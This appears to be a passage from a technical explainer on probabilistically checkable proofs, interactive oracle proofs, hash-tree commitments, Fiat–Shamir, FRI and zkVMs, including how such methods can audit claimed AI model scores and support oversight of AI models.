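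The specification S must be a formal predicate, meaning a yes-or-no rule that a computer can apply, such as "the output is in increasing order". A requirement like "the contract is fair to the buyer" would first have to be replaced with conditions that a program can test.

A proof shows that the output meets the specification, but the specification may be wrong. If it requires only a list in increasing order, a sorting program that ignores its input and returns some other ordered list still has a valid proof. Encoding does not help, because it preserves the wrong specification.

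The wording of the specification also affects how much work the producer has to do. Babai and colleagues give the example of showing that a number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. If the specification demands such a divisor as the witness, the producer has to find one, which can be extremely hard for large numbers. Other tests can show that a number is composite without finding a divisor.

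### Data availability sampling

Ethereum, a public blockchain, now uses encoding to check large amounts of data by sampling. Services called rollups process transactions elsewhere and publish the transaction data on Ethereum in large packages called blobs. The network's computers, called nodes, need to check that the publisher has released all of it, because others may need it to verify the transactions.

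Ethereum uses an erasure code, the same kind of redundancy that protected the stored files described earlier, so that sampling can reveal even a small missing piece. According to Consensys' *PeerDAS*, the documentation for one of the programs that nodes run, the code doubles the size of each blob and divides the result into 128 parts, any 64 of which are enough to rebuild the blob. To hide even one byte of the blob, someone would therefore have to withhold at least 65 parts.

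A random request then succeeds with probability at most 63/128. The chance that 30 random requests all succeed is below 2^−30, or about one in a billion, however large the blob is. Without the code, a publisher could hide one of the 64 original parts, and 30 requests for different parts would miss it 53% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the publisher cannot tailor its answers to each node, because otherwise it could release only the parts that one node asks for. The publisher also does the encoding, so it could release 128 parts that do not belong to any single blob. Nodes guard against this by checking each part against a short cryptographic commitment to the whole blob.

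The system, called PeerDAS, has been running on Ethereum's main network since 3 December 2025. Before then, every full node downloaded every blob. *PeerDAS Has Been Live for 8 Months* (Antoine, 2026) reports that each node now holds a fixed slice of the data, and that a monitoring tool samples nodes to check whether they have their slices. The extended blobs form the rows of a table, and a node downloads whole columns, so each sample covers every blob in a block.

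A node's slice is fixed, so a publisher could predict it and fool that node by releasing only the columns it holds. Fooling the whole network is much harder, because if each node held eight randomly assigned columns and the publisher released fewer than half of all columns, on average fewer than one node in 256 would find all eight of its columns.

Since no node has to download everything, the network can carry more data without a matching increase in each node's work. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Update 002* (2025) set out plans to raise the number of blobs in steps. Benedikt and Francesco point out in *Revisiting Secure DAS in One and Two Dimensions* that nodes in the first version cannot exchange anything smaller than a column, so a node cannot help restore lost data by rebuilding only part of it.

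Successful sampling shows that the data is available, but the transactions in it may still be invalid.

### Proofs about plain artifacts

Many artifacts arrive in plain form, and nobody will encode them. A producer can still attach a proof that makes such an artifact easier to check, but the checker then learns only that the artifact is close to a correct one.

*Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2005) calls such a proof a PCP of proximity. The checker can query both the artifact and the proof, and reads of either count towards its total. A correct artifact has a proof that the checker always accepts. If an artifact is ε-far from correct, the checker rejects it with substantial probability, whatever proof comes with it. The 1991 checker could confirm that a graph is three-colourable if the graph came in encoded form. A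 PCP of proximity works on the ordinary table of edges but shows only that the graph is close to a three-colourable one.

The PCP for quadratic equations from the previous section needs one more test to become a PCP of proximity. Suppose the artifact is a string of n bits that should satisfy a fixed list of equations. The producer supplies the tables L and Q for some solution u. The checker first runs the usual 12-read test on the tables. It then picks a random position i, reads bit i of the artifact and compares it with uᵢ, which it recovers from L by self-correction with two reads.

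If the tables fail the 12-read test with probability at least 1/12, then 53 runs catch them 99% of the time. Otherwise the tables are close to the correct tables for some solution u. An artifact that is ε-far from every solution differs from this u in more than a fraction ε of its positions. Self-correction gives the right value of uᵢ with probability at least 11/12, so each comparison exposes a difference with probability greater than 11ε/12. For ε = 1%, 501 comparisons find a difference 99% of the time. For any n, the checker then makes about 2,140 reads, only 501 of them in the artifact.

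The three-bit conditions that were hard to test without a proof are equations of this kind, so the tables cut the number of reads from a multiple of n to a constant. But the tables are far too long to use for any realistic n. The 2006 construction by Ben-Sasson and colleagues has much shorter proofs and covers every property in NP. It can also detect smaller deviations as the artifact grows, down to a fraction of one over a power of log t.

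If the correct artifacts are all far apart, however, closeness is enough to identify one of them. This is the case when the artifact must be a valid encoding of a correct program. An accepted string is close to only one such encoding, and decoding it recovers a program that is exactly correct. The 1991 result is therefore a special case of PCPs of proximity.

### Checking lists with a producer's help

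For some tasks, the proof can be much simpler. Ergün and colleagues describe a company that gives advertisers a list of the machines that visited its website. The company could inflate the list by repeating entries. If a list has a million entries and each appears twice, a checker without a proof needs about 1,500 reads, as mentioned earlier, to have a good chance of finding a repeat.

With the company's help, the checker picks a random position, reads the entry there and tells the company only the entry. The company must reply with the position, which it can always do if all entries are different. If the entry appears twice, the company cannot know which copy the checker read, so it gives the wrong position at least half the time. Seven tries expose the list of repeated pairs more than 99% of the time. If only 1% of the entries are surplus copies, each try has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing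 a repeat, so 919 tries give the same confidence. The company can also write its answers down in advance as a sorted list of entries and their positions, which the checker searches by binary search.

Pointers can also show that one list is a rearrangement of another. For each entry in the first list, the producer records where it appears in the second, and for each entry in the second, where it came from in the first. The checker follows a few random pointers to the second list and back. If it returns to a different position, two entries in the first list may share one entry in the second. The spot-checker for sorting programs described earlier assumed no repeated entries, but this method works with repeats too.

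Ergün and colleagues also show how a producer can prove that an optimisation problem has a good solution, such as a packing of items into a small number of bins. The proof is as long as the solution, up to logarithmic factors, but the checker's running time is only a power of log n. The result is again approximate. A producer that knows how to divide a network into two groups with a million links between them can convince the checker that some division has at least 990,000. The proof does not rule out a better division.

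### Replacing the proof with a conversation

A PCP of proximity can be very long, and somebody has to store it. In an interactive proof of proximity, the producer instead answers a series of questions, and the checker reads every answer in full.

Suppose a producer claims that 60% of the bits in a string of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, are ones. Couteau and colleagues describe a method for checking such claims and credit it to Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*:

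1. The producer states how many ones each half of the string contains.
2. The checker confirms that both numbers are possible and that they add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker picks one half at random, and the two repeat the procedure on that half.
4. After 20 rounds, a single bit remains. The checker reads it and compares it with the producer's last claim.

If the true share is 59%, the producer has overstated the number of ones by 0.01 per bit. It can shift this surplus between the halves but can't remove it, because the counts it claims for the two halves must add up to the count it claimed for the whole. Since the checker picks a half at random, the surplus per bit stays at 0.01 on average in every round. At the end, the claimed and true values of a single bit differ by 0.01 on average, and since both are 0 or 1, they must disagree at least 1% of the time. Running the procedure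 459 times, with one read each time, exposes the false claim with 99% probability, whereas estimating the share to within one percentage point without the producer's help took about 18,400 reads.

Rothblum and colleagues showed that interactive proofs of proximity exist for a very large class of properties, those that many processors working in parallel can decide quickly. The checker can read fewer bits of the artifact if it exchanges more bits of messages. In Aaronson and colleagues' summary, a checker that reads τ bits of an n-bit artifact needs roughly n/τ bits of messages, multiplied by an extra factor that a 2020 improvement reduced to a power of log n. For a trillion-bit dataset, a checker that reads a million bits would need about a million bits of messages before this factor is applied. If the factor were (log₂ n)², it would multiply the messages by about 1,600.

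The trade-off between reads and message length is probably unavoidable. Under a strong cryptographic assumption, some properties require the number of reads multiplied by the length of the messages to be at least proportional to n. The checker also needs on the order of 1/ε reads, however long its exchange with the producer is. A PCP of proximity avoids the first limit because the checker reads only a few bits of a long proof, but something must keep the producer from changing the proof between queries.

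If the producer sends one short proof and nothing more, the benefit varies greatly by property. Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish (2020), in *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms*, discuss a property that a checker can test with a constant number of reads when given a proof of about log n bits, but that requires almost n reads without one. Gur and Rothblum, who first established this gap, also found properties for which even a proof of length proportional to n hardly reduces the number of reads.

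All these methods normally count every position equally. Aaronson and colleagues instead measure distance by weighting positions according to an unknown probability distribution, from which the checker can draw samples. For distances down to about 1/√n, the checker needs on the order of √n reads, samples and bits of messages, up to logarithmic factors. This would suit a dataset in which some records are used far more often than others.

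### Auditing a claimed average score

For some claims, it is enough to check that they are close to true. If a company says that its model answers 90% of questions correctly, an auditor does not usually care whether the true figure is 89.9%. Couteau and colleagues study such claims. The hundredfold saving described earlier arises because the owner makes about 1/g² evaluations and the auditor makes only about 1/g, where g is the gap between the largest tolerable error and the smallest error the auditor must reject.

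A simple spot-check achieves this. Suppose the auditor tolerates errors of up to one percentage point and must reject errors above two points, so g is one point:

1. The auditor collects random inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and returns every score.
3. The auditor rejects if the average of these scores is more than 1.25 points from the claim.
4. Otherwise, it evaluates the model on a few randomly chosen inputs and rejects if any of its scores differs from the owner's.

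With 295,000 inputs, the model's true average on the sample is within 0.25 points of its average on the population at least 95% of the time. If the claim is wrong by more than two points, the sample's true average is then more than 1.75 points from the claim. To pass the third step, the owner must shift the average by more than half a point, which means falsifying more than one score in 200. Checking 598 scores exposes this 95% of the time. An auditor working alone would have to collect and evaluate about 74,000 inputs. The owner's help cuts the auditor's evaluations by more than 99%, but the auditor has to collect four times as many inputs.

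Couteau and colleagues prove that the growth rates cannot improve. Changing the outcomes on a random fraction 1.5g of the inputs makes a barely acceptable claim false. The owner can still answer as if nothing had changed, and the auditor notices only if it evaluates one of the changed inputs, which takes about 1/g evaluations. With g = 1%, the formal bound requires only six evaluations, so it is a better guide to the growth rate than to the actual number needed.

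The owner must also do its share of the work. An auditor without help could run the honest owner's procedure as well as its own, so the two procedures together must make at least as many evaluations as an unaided audit, on the order of 1/g².

The auditor must still collect the inputs itself, because a dishonest owner can behave as though the population were one on which the claim is true. Detecting this takes on the order of 1/g² inputs for scores that are not close to 0% or 100%, no matter how many messages the two parties exchange. Checking a claim that a model never produces harmful output takes only on the order of 1/g inputs, because a single counterexample refutes it.

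If a public program generates inputs from random numbers, the auditor can avoid collecting so many and generate only those it checks. The model, the program and the scoring rules must be final before a public event, such as a lottery draw, determines the random numbers. Many auditors can then use the same set of inputs, and the owner runs the model on it only once. If a 5% chance of a misleading sample is acceptable, then by the paper's formula a set that supports 100 criteria needs to be only 2.25 times as large as a set for one. Each new criterion may still require new human judgments.

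A certificate based on generated inputs applies only to generated inputs. If no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between generated and real data, the overall score also differs by at most one point. Scores for small groups can differ much more. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated data, the paper's bound allows a difference of up to 50 points. The certificate also expires when the owner updates the model.

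### When the two sides score differently

The simple spot-check rejects after one mismatch. This is too strict when people do the scoring, because an honest owner's raters will sometimes disagree with the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues therefore use the repeated halving described above and compare the two sides' scores for the one item that remains. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and differ by 0.3, the auditor records a mismatch with probability 0.3. The auditor accepts if the share of mismatches over many runs is at most g/2.

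Let κ be an upper limit on the average difference between the two sides' scores. Disagreement can add κ to the apparent error of an honest claim and subtract κ from that of a false one, so the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ, and the protocol works only if κ is less than half of g. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to g/(g − 2κ)² for the auditor and 1/(g − 2κ)² for the owner. With a gap of one percentage point, both numbers increase about sixfold if raters give opposite verdicts on 0.3% of answers, and the protocol stops working if they do so on 0.5%.

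Human judgments often differ by more than that. In *Between the Commits*, a person disagreed with 6.7% of the verdicts that language models had given on proposed fixes. If an auditor and an owner disagreed that often, the protocol could only separate claims more than 13.4 points apart. The two sides must also know beforehand the most they could disagree, because the protocol does not measure it. The score it certifies is the average from the owner's raters, which may differ from the auditor's average by up to κ.

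## How is the producer kept from changing its answers?

A PCP's guarantee assumes that the producer writes down the whole proof before the checker picks which positions to read. The tables in the quadratic-equations PCP are usually far too long to write down, and a producer that calculates entries on request can fit each answer to the questions it has already received.

Take the false system from that PCP, which has no solution: u₁u₂ + u₃ = 1, u₁u₃ + u₂ = 1 and u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1. Suppose the producer starts from u = (1, 0, 1), which breaks only the last equation, and the checker leaves the equation test until the end:

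1. The checker asks ten questions for the linearity and consistency tests. The producer answers from the correct tables for u, so both tests succeed.
2. The checker adds up a random selection of the equations, whose left side corresponds to a position c in the table Q. It asks for Q(r) at a random position r, and the producer answers correctly.
3. The checker asks for Q(c + r). The producer subtracts r to find c, which reveals the equations that the checker added up.
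4. If the last equation is among them, the producer gives the wrong bit. Otherwise it gives the correct one. The sum comes out right either way.

Any fixed pair of tables would fail at least one run in twelve on average, but this producer passes every run, so repeating the test never exposes it. Sending all twelve questions at once doesn't help, because the producer can read them all before answering. The polynomial check on a program's trace has the same weakness, because a producer that learns the random point x before giving W(x) can compute a passing value by division.

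### Asking a second copy

In 1991, Babai and colleagues suggested that the producer could save space by supplying a program that computes any entry of the proof on request. They noticed that such a program could adapt its answers to earlier questions, so they proposed running a replica of it separately. The checker puts all its questions to the original, then picks one at random and puts it to the replica. If the two answers differ, the checker rejects the proof.

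The replica receives only one question, so its answer can depend only on that question. Its answers therefore form a fixed table. In the example, this table would fail the twelve-question test with probability at least 1/12. When the table would fail, the original can pass only by giving at least one answer that differs from the table. The checker sends the replica that question with probability at least 1/12, so each run exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/144.

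Reducing the soundness error to 1% then takes 661 runs of 13 questions each, or 8,593 questions. The same test on a written proof takes 636 reads.

This method needs no cryptography and works against a producer with unlimited computing power, but the two copies must not communicate. If the replica can find out what the original was asked, through a shared disk or a network connection, it can repeat the same false answer. A checker can isolate the copies on its own machines, but it can't easily confirm that a company has isolated them in the company's data centre. A checker that controls the machine can instead use one copy and restore it to an earlier state before each question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for AI models.

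### Committing to the proof with a hash tree

In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how a single producer could bind itself to a long proof without sending it. His protocol uses a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short one, here 32 bytes. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash.

Suppose the proof has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion:

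1. The producer hashes each entry to make the leaves of a tree. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together, which halves the number of hashes, and repeats this 30 times until one hash remains. It sends this hash, called the root, to the checker.
2. The checker chooses random positions and sends them to the producer.
3. For each position, the producer sends the entry and the 30 neighbouring hashes on the path from its leaf to the root. At 32 bytes each, these take up 960 bytes.
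4. The checker hashes the entry, combines it with the first neighbour, combines the result with the next, and so on up the tree. It rejects if it does not arrive at the root. If every path is correct, it runs the PCP's tests on the entries.

The root is a commitment, a short message that binds the producer to one long string. To give two different entries for the same position, the producer would need two paths that start differently and end at the same root. Somewhere along those paths, two different inputs would have the same hash, and collision resistance rules out finding such a pair. The adaptive producer in the example must therefore fix its answer for Q(c + r) before it receives r or c.

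If each entry is one bit, the whole proof is 134 MB. Opening 636 positions takes at most 611 KB of hashes, and it can take less because paths that meet near the root can share some of them.

A producer can also use a hash tree to commit to a plain artifact before a spot-check. A million-line program needs a tree with 20 levels, so a checker who samples 299 lines receives those lines and at most 191 KB of hashes.

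Collisions always exist because there are more possible strings than hashes. Finding one for an ideal 32-byte hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but a producer with unlimited computing power could do it. Cryptographers therefore call Kilian's protocol an argument and reserve "proof" for systems that are sound against any producer.

### Removing the conversation

Kilian's checker has to take part in the exchange. A recording of it would not convince anyone else, because the producer and the checker could have agreed on the positions beforehand. This is a problem for a company that wants to publish a proof for millions of people to check.

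In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the back-and-forth between the two parties in identification schemes, and Silvio Micali later applied it to Kilian's protocol. The producer hashes the claim together with the root, and the hash determines the positions. It publishes the root, the entries and the paths as one message. Anyone can recompute the positions and check the entries and paths. The producer cannot choose the root to suit the positions, because any change to the proof changes the root, which leads to new positions that it cannot predict.

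The producer can, however, keep trying until a false proof passes. Suppose a false proof passes 1% of the time. In a live exchange, the checker would see about 99 failures for every success. Offline, the producer can calculate which positions will be checked, see that the proof would fail, change one unimportant entry and calculate new positions. Each change requires only about 30 new hashes in the tree. After about 100 attempts, the producer has a proof that passes and can submit it without revealing the failures.

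The soundness error must therefore be small enough that no realistic number of attempts will succeed. At a billion attempts a second, a cheating producer would succeed after about 18 minutes on average if the error were 2^−40, and after about 40 trillion years if it were 2^−100. For the quadratic-equations PCP, reaching 2^−100 takes 797 runs and 9,564 reads, about 15 times as many as reaching 1%. With a 960-byte path for each read, the message grows to as much as 9.2 MB.

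The Fiat–Shamir method also requires more of the hash function than collision resistance. Its usual security proof treats the hash as a random function, so the producer can learn the positions for a given root only by evaluating it. Real hash functions are short public programs, not random functions. In 2025, researchers showed that Fiat–Shamir can fail for some proof systems that are sound when run interactively, and designers concluded that a security proof based on a random function does not guarantee that a deployed system is safe.

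### Interactive oracle proofs

According to Guan and colleagues, most practical proof systems start from an interactive oracle proof (IOP). In an IOP, the producer sends several long messages, and the checker sends a random value after each one. The checker reads only a few positions of each message. An IOP can be much shorter than a PCP because the producer only has to prepare for the random values that the checker chose.

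FRI, a low-degree test that Eli Ben-Sasson, Iddo Bentov and others published in 2018, shows how this works. The producer has written down a table of values of a polynomial P and wants to show that its degree is low. The test splits P into its even and odd powers:

P(X) = E(X²) + X·O(X²).

For example, if P(X) = 5 + 3X + 2X² + 7X³, then E(Y) = 5 + 2Y and O(Y) = 3 + 7Y. The checker chooses a random number β, and the producer writes a second table for the polynomial E(Y) + βO(Y). If β = 2, the polynomial is 11 + 16Y. The degree falls from three to one, and the new table is half as long as the old one.

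To check the step, the checker picks a point x and reads P(x) and P(−x). Half their sum is E(x²), and their difference divided by 2x is O(x²), so the checker can calculate what the second table should contain at x². In the example, P(1) = 17 and P(−1) = −3, so E(1) = 7 and O(1) = 10. The second table should therefore contain 7 + 2 × 10 = 27 at 1, and it does.

A polynomial with 2²⁰ coefficients, enough for a program trace of a million steps, becomes a constant after 20 such rounds. If the first table has 2²⁴ entries, the later tables together have fewer. Following one point through every round takes about 40 reads, and the checker repeats this from several starting points.

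The producer must write the first table before it learns β. Otherwise, it could choose E and O so that their high powers cancel in E + βO, and the second table would have low degree even though the first did not. A PCP is written in full before the checker chooses β, so it would need a second table for every possible β. In a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements, that is about 2⁶⁴ tables for the first round alone.

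Deployed systems usually commit to each table with a hash tree and get each random value by hashing everything the producer has sent so far. A cheating producer can therefore retry each round separately. Suppose an interactive protocol has 100 rounds and a false claim passes each with probability 1/2. In a live exchange, it passes them all with probability 2^−100. When the random values come from hashes, the producer can retry each round offline until it succeeds before moving to the next, which takes about 200 attempts in total. Designers therefore have to limit the error of each round as well as the total error.

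Flock, a 2026 system for proving that a large batch of hashes is correct, is designed so that cheating in any round takes about 2¹²⁸ units of work. Guan and colleagues ran the same interactive oracle proof (IOP) with a checker that monitors every attempt, and accepted a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰.

### Are the assumptions still safe?

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a standard assumption about how hard some problems are. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no values can be chosen to satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of up to three literals to be true. Under ETH, solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ > 0. The new algorithms supposedly need only 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n.

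Researchers disagreed about how to treat the claims. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) calls the hypothesis false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes only of what follows "if the reported bounds hold". The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of it. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the results as claims.

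A refutation would not affect the soundness of PCPs, IOPs or the replica method, because none of them assumes that a problem is hard. It would weaken some of the conclusions that researchers draw from PCPs, such as that an algorithm needs almost exponential time to guarantee satisfying noticeably more than 7/8 of the conditions in a satisfiable list. Many of these conclusions could still hold under an older and weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues point to, which rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict that hypothesis.

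Hash trees and Fiat–Shamir depend on hard problems, and a computer can express the search for a collision as a 3-SAT problem. But the new algorithms offer no practical way to solve it. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, assume OpenAI's proof is correct and work out its constants. If there are at most a few conditions per variable, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every possibility only when the combined number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits, which is too many variables and conditions for any computer to write down.

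Even after improvements, Anthropic's algorithm breaks even with the best known methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, according to Majdoddin (2026) in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. He argues that no algorithm with the same basic structure could beat those methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Anthropic's models developed the paper's proofs under his direction, so the paper also needs independent checking.

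Some proof systems commit to a polynomial with a point on an elliptic curve instead of a hash tree, which can make proofs much shorter. Ethereum commits to its blobs this way. These commitments are secure only if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find how many times a known point must be added to itself to reach another. Several preprints from October and November 2026 claim to solve it in subexponential time. A practical version would let a producer forge such commitments, but would not affect systems that use only hashing.

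These preprints build on the counting methods in the OpenAI and Anthropic papers, so they depend on unreviewed work. Satoru Kanno (菅野) examined one of the preprints in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that 'ECDSA has been broken'?"). He found that for P-256, a widely used curve, one step of the method would take far more work than the best existing attack. He saw no reason to lower the estimate that breaking the curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, though he did not rule out faster versions of the method. According to the preprint, Lean has checked all its theorems, but Kanno could not find public proofs that cover them all.

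Some designers might turn to lattices, another source of hard problems for cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation by ChatGPT that extends the approach to some lattice problems. The paper also assumes the unreviewed results and claims no practical attack.

Guan and colleagues cite the ETH and elliptic-curve claims as a reason to question whether AI oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions at all. The calculations by Dias and Lima, Majdoddin and Kanno give no sign of immediate danger, but they cover only particular algorithms, and a cryptographic assumption has to hold against every algorithm a producer might find.

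## What does it cost to produce and check such a proof?

A proof that a program ran correctly usually takes far more work to produce than the run itself, and far less to check. Whether it is worth producing therefore depends on how many parties want to check the same result. Suppose that repeating the computation costs T, producing the proof costs an extra P, checking it costs V, and k parties want to be sure of the result. The proof pays if

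P + kV < kT.

Suppose a computation takes one hour to run, and its proof takes 1,000 machine-hours to produce and one second to check. Each checker saves just under an hour by checking the proof instead of repeating the computation, so the proof reduces the total computing time only if there are at least 1,001 checkers. If there are 10,000, repeating the computation would take 10,000 hours in total, while producing the proof would take 1,000 hours and all the checks together would take less than three.

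The rule gives every party's hours the same weight. An hour of computing may be a much greater burden on a phone than in a data centre, and then each term needs its own weight. A proof can also be worth having when nobody else can repeat the computation, for instance because the input is private. If all 10,000 parties trust one member of the group, that member can repeat the computation for everyone in an hour, and no proof is needed.

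### The first working system

PCPs were long considered hopelessly impractical. SCI (Scalable Computational Integrity), published in 2017, was the first working system to use the main PCP techniques, including composition. It produced proofs for program runs of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) steps on a simple simulated processor.

The test claim was that no subset of a list of n numbers adds up to a given target, and one of the test programs tried all 2^n subsets. The researchers calculated that, with a soundness error of about 2^−80, checking the proof on a laptop would become faster than rerunning this program at n = 22. They could not yet reach that size. Their tests of producing the proof, on a 32-core server with 512 GB of memory, stopped at n = 16, which has 64 times fewer subsets.

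The break-even point also depends on how fast the plain program is. A cleverer program needs only about 2^(n/2) steps, and checking the proof did not become faster than running it until n = 48. This program also stores more data in memory, which makes proofs longer. To show that every value read from memory is the one last written there, SCI's producer lists the memory accesses both in order of time and in order of address. In the list ordered by address, each read must match the entry just before it, so the checker only has to compare neighbours. But the producer must also prove that both lists contain the same accesses.

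These break-even points compare only the checker's time with the time a rerun takes. At n = 22 the two are about equal, so no number of checkers would save enough time to make up for the producer's work. The proof could save time overall only for larger n.

### Reads and folding

If each independent read has a 1/2 chance of exposing a false claim, the detection formula for random samples gives a soundness error of 2^−100 after 100 reads. The error of about 2^−40 that Guan and colleagues accepted would take 40 reads. If the chance is 1% per read, reaching 2^−100 takes 6,897 reads.

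Designers can raise p by making the proof more redundant. Most current systems record a program's trace as a table of values of a low-degree polynomial, called a Reed–Solomon code. If the table is eight times as long as the trace, any two valid tables differ in at least 7/8 of their entries, but the producer has to compute, store and hash eight entries for every value in the trace.

FRI, the folding test described in the previous section, checks whether such a table is close to a valid one. In each run, the checker follows one random point through all the folded tables. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity*, work out the cost for a table of n entries:

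- The producer needs fewer than 6n arithmetic operations, and the folded tables add fewer than n/3 entries.
- The checker makes 2 log₂ n reads per run and needs at most 21 log₂ n operations.

For a table of 2²⁴ (about 17 million) entries, the producer performs about 100 million operations. The checker makes 48 reads and performs at most 504 operations per run.

In earlier tests of this kind, each round could halve a table's distance from the nearest valid one. After ten rounds, a table that started 50% away might be less than 0.05% away, and random reads would almost never detect the errors. Designers therefore used only a few rounds, each of which shrank the table drastically and took more work. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that FRI loses almost none of the distance per round, so it can use many rounds that each take little work.

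FRI still adds work for the producer. When the table is eight times as long as the trace, 6n operations amount to up to 48 for each value in the trace. The producer also has to fill in the table and hash it, and a real processor has many values to record at each step. If there is only one checker, and its computing time costs the same as the producer's, repeating the computation is therefore normally cheaper than producing and checking a proof.

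### The proximity-gap conjectures

The number of runs needed depends on how far the producer's table is from every valid one. If a share γ of its entries would have to change to make it valid, each run ideally detects the error with probability γ. When the claim is false, the producer may have to commit to a table that is very far from valid, but designers can rely only on distances for which the analysis of the test holds.

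The following numbers are for a table of 2²⁴ entries, eight times as long as the trace. Coding theory guarantees that at most a few valid tables lie within a distance called the Johnson radius of any given table. A working system would stay slightly below each limit and need slightly more runs.

| Largest distance the analysis covers | Chance of exposure per run | Runs for an error of 2^−100 | Total reads |
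|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the 2017 paper | 15.6% | 409 | 19,632 |
| Half the distance between valid tables | 43.8% | 121 | 5,808 |
| An intermediate bound from 2020 | 50% | 100 | 4,800 |
| Johnson radius | 64.6% | 67 | 3,216 |
| Full distance between valid tables (conjectured) | 87.5% | 34 | 1,632 |

Folding is the difficult step. In each round, the checker picks a random number β, and the producer combines two tables f and g into f + βg. If f and g are valid, so is the combination, but the combination can also happen to be close to valid when f and g are far from it. A proximity gap guarantees that this is rare. Unless f and g are both close to valid, fewer than a certain number a of the q possible values of β make the combination close, so the checker picks one of those values with probability less than a/q.

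Many designers relied on the conjecture that such gaps exist almost up to the full distance, where a grows no faster than a fixed power of n. In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of the conjecture, including ones behind FRI and its successors STIR and WHIR. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) showed that for every fixed power of n, some Reed–Solomon codes violate the conjecture. Its counterexamples use fields whose size is a power of two, and it left open whether the conjecture holds for fields of prime size, which matter more in practice.

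*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a counterexample in prime fields too. It applies only within a margin of the full distance that shrinks like 1/log n, so gaps may still exist across a wide range above the Johnson radius. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved strong gaps for codes that evaluate the polynomial at random points. However, FRI needs specially structured points because its folding pairs them up.

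A designer who used the old conjecture to justify 34 runs can now either switch to the 67 that the Johnson radius supports, which roughly doubles the reads, or rely on a weaker conjecture. Crites and Stewart proposed some, according to an announcement by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025). Proofs may take a long time, because both 2025 papers show that strong enough gaps would also settle long-open questions about how many valid tables can lie near a single string.

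For distances below the Johnson radius, the 2025 paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues also reduced the proven value of a from the order of n² to the order of n. For n = 2²⁰ and q = 2¹²⁰, ignoring constants, this lowers the producer's chance of getting lucky from 2^−80 to 2^−100. A system that needs 2^−100 previously had proven security only at the smaller distances in the table. It can now work near the Johnson radius, which cuts the runs from 100 to 67.

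Disproving the conjecture removes an argument that no false proof can pass, but it does not by itself give a producer such a proof. Ben-Sasson and colleagues constructed an attack on one stage of a proof system, using an impossible claim about values that rise by one at every step around a closed loop. With probability on the order of 1/n, the cheating producer gets tables much closer to valid ones than they should be. For n = 2²⁰ that probability is about one in a million, ignoring constants, and a larger field does not reduce it. The attack requires a string with an extremely large number of valid tables nearby, so the damage it can do depends on the same open questions about codes.

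### Virtual machines and neural networks

A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) runs an ordinary program on a simulated processor and proves that every step followed the processor's rules. Developers can write normal code instead of translating each program into polynomials by hand. Ben-Sasson and colleagues list about a dozen active or planned zkVMs that use FRI, including SP1, Risc-0 and S-two. All of them are for blockchains, where a high P is easier to justify because thousands of computers would otherwise repeat the same computation.

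Neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, and specialised proof systems can exploit that structure. One of them, zkGPT, proves that the language model GPT-2 produced a given output. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the proof takes less than 25 seconds to produce and is about 101 KB long. For operations that are awkward to express as polynomials, such as normalising a list of numbers, the producer supplies the result and proves that it is right, without proving every step of the calculation.

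GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. If a plain run took 25 milliseconds, a 25-second proof would take 1,000 times as long on the same hardware, and it would save computation only if about 1,000 parties would otherwise repeat the run. According to the survey, zkGPT does not yet handle long outputs. It also works with quantised arithmetic, which rounds the model's numbers to a limited set of values, so its proof does not cover an answer from the full-precision model.

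A proof of this kind also does not show that the answer is true. If GPT-2 gives a wrong answer, the producer can still prove that GPT-2 gave it.

### Proving that a check was run

For a long artifact such as a million-line program, the most direct use of a zkVM is to have one party run a full check and prove that the artifact passed. The check could be a compiler, a test suite or the kernel of a proof assistant, which is the small program that verifies each step of a formal proof. It could work like this:

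1. The producer publishes a hash of the artifact.
2. It runs the check inside a zkVM, with the artifact as input.
3. It publishes a proof that it knows a file with this hash for which the check returns "pass".
4. A user verifies the proof, hashes their own copy of the artifact and compares the hashes.

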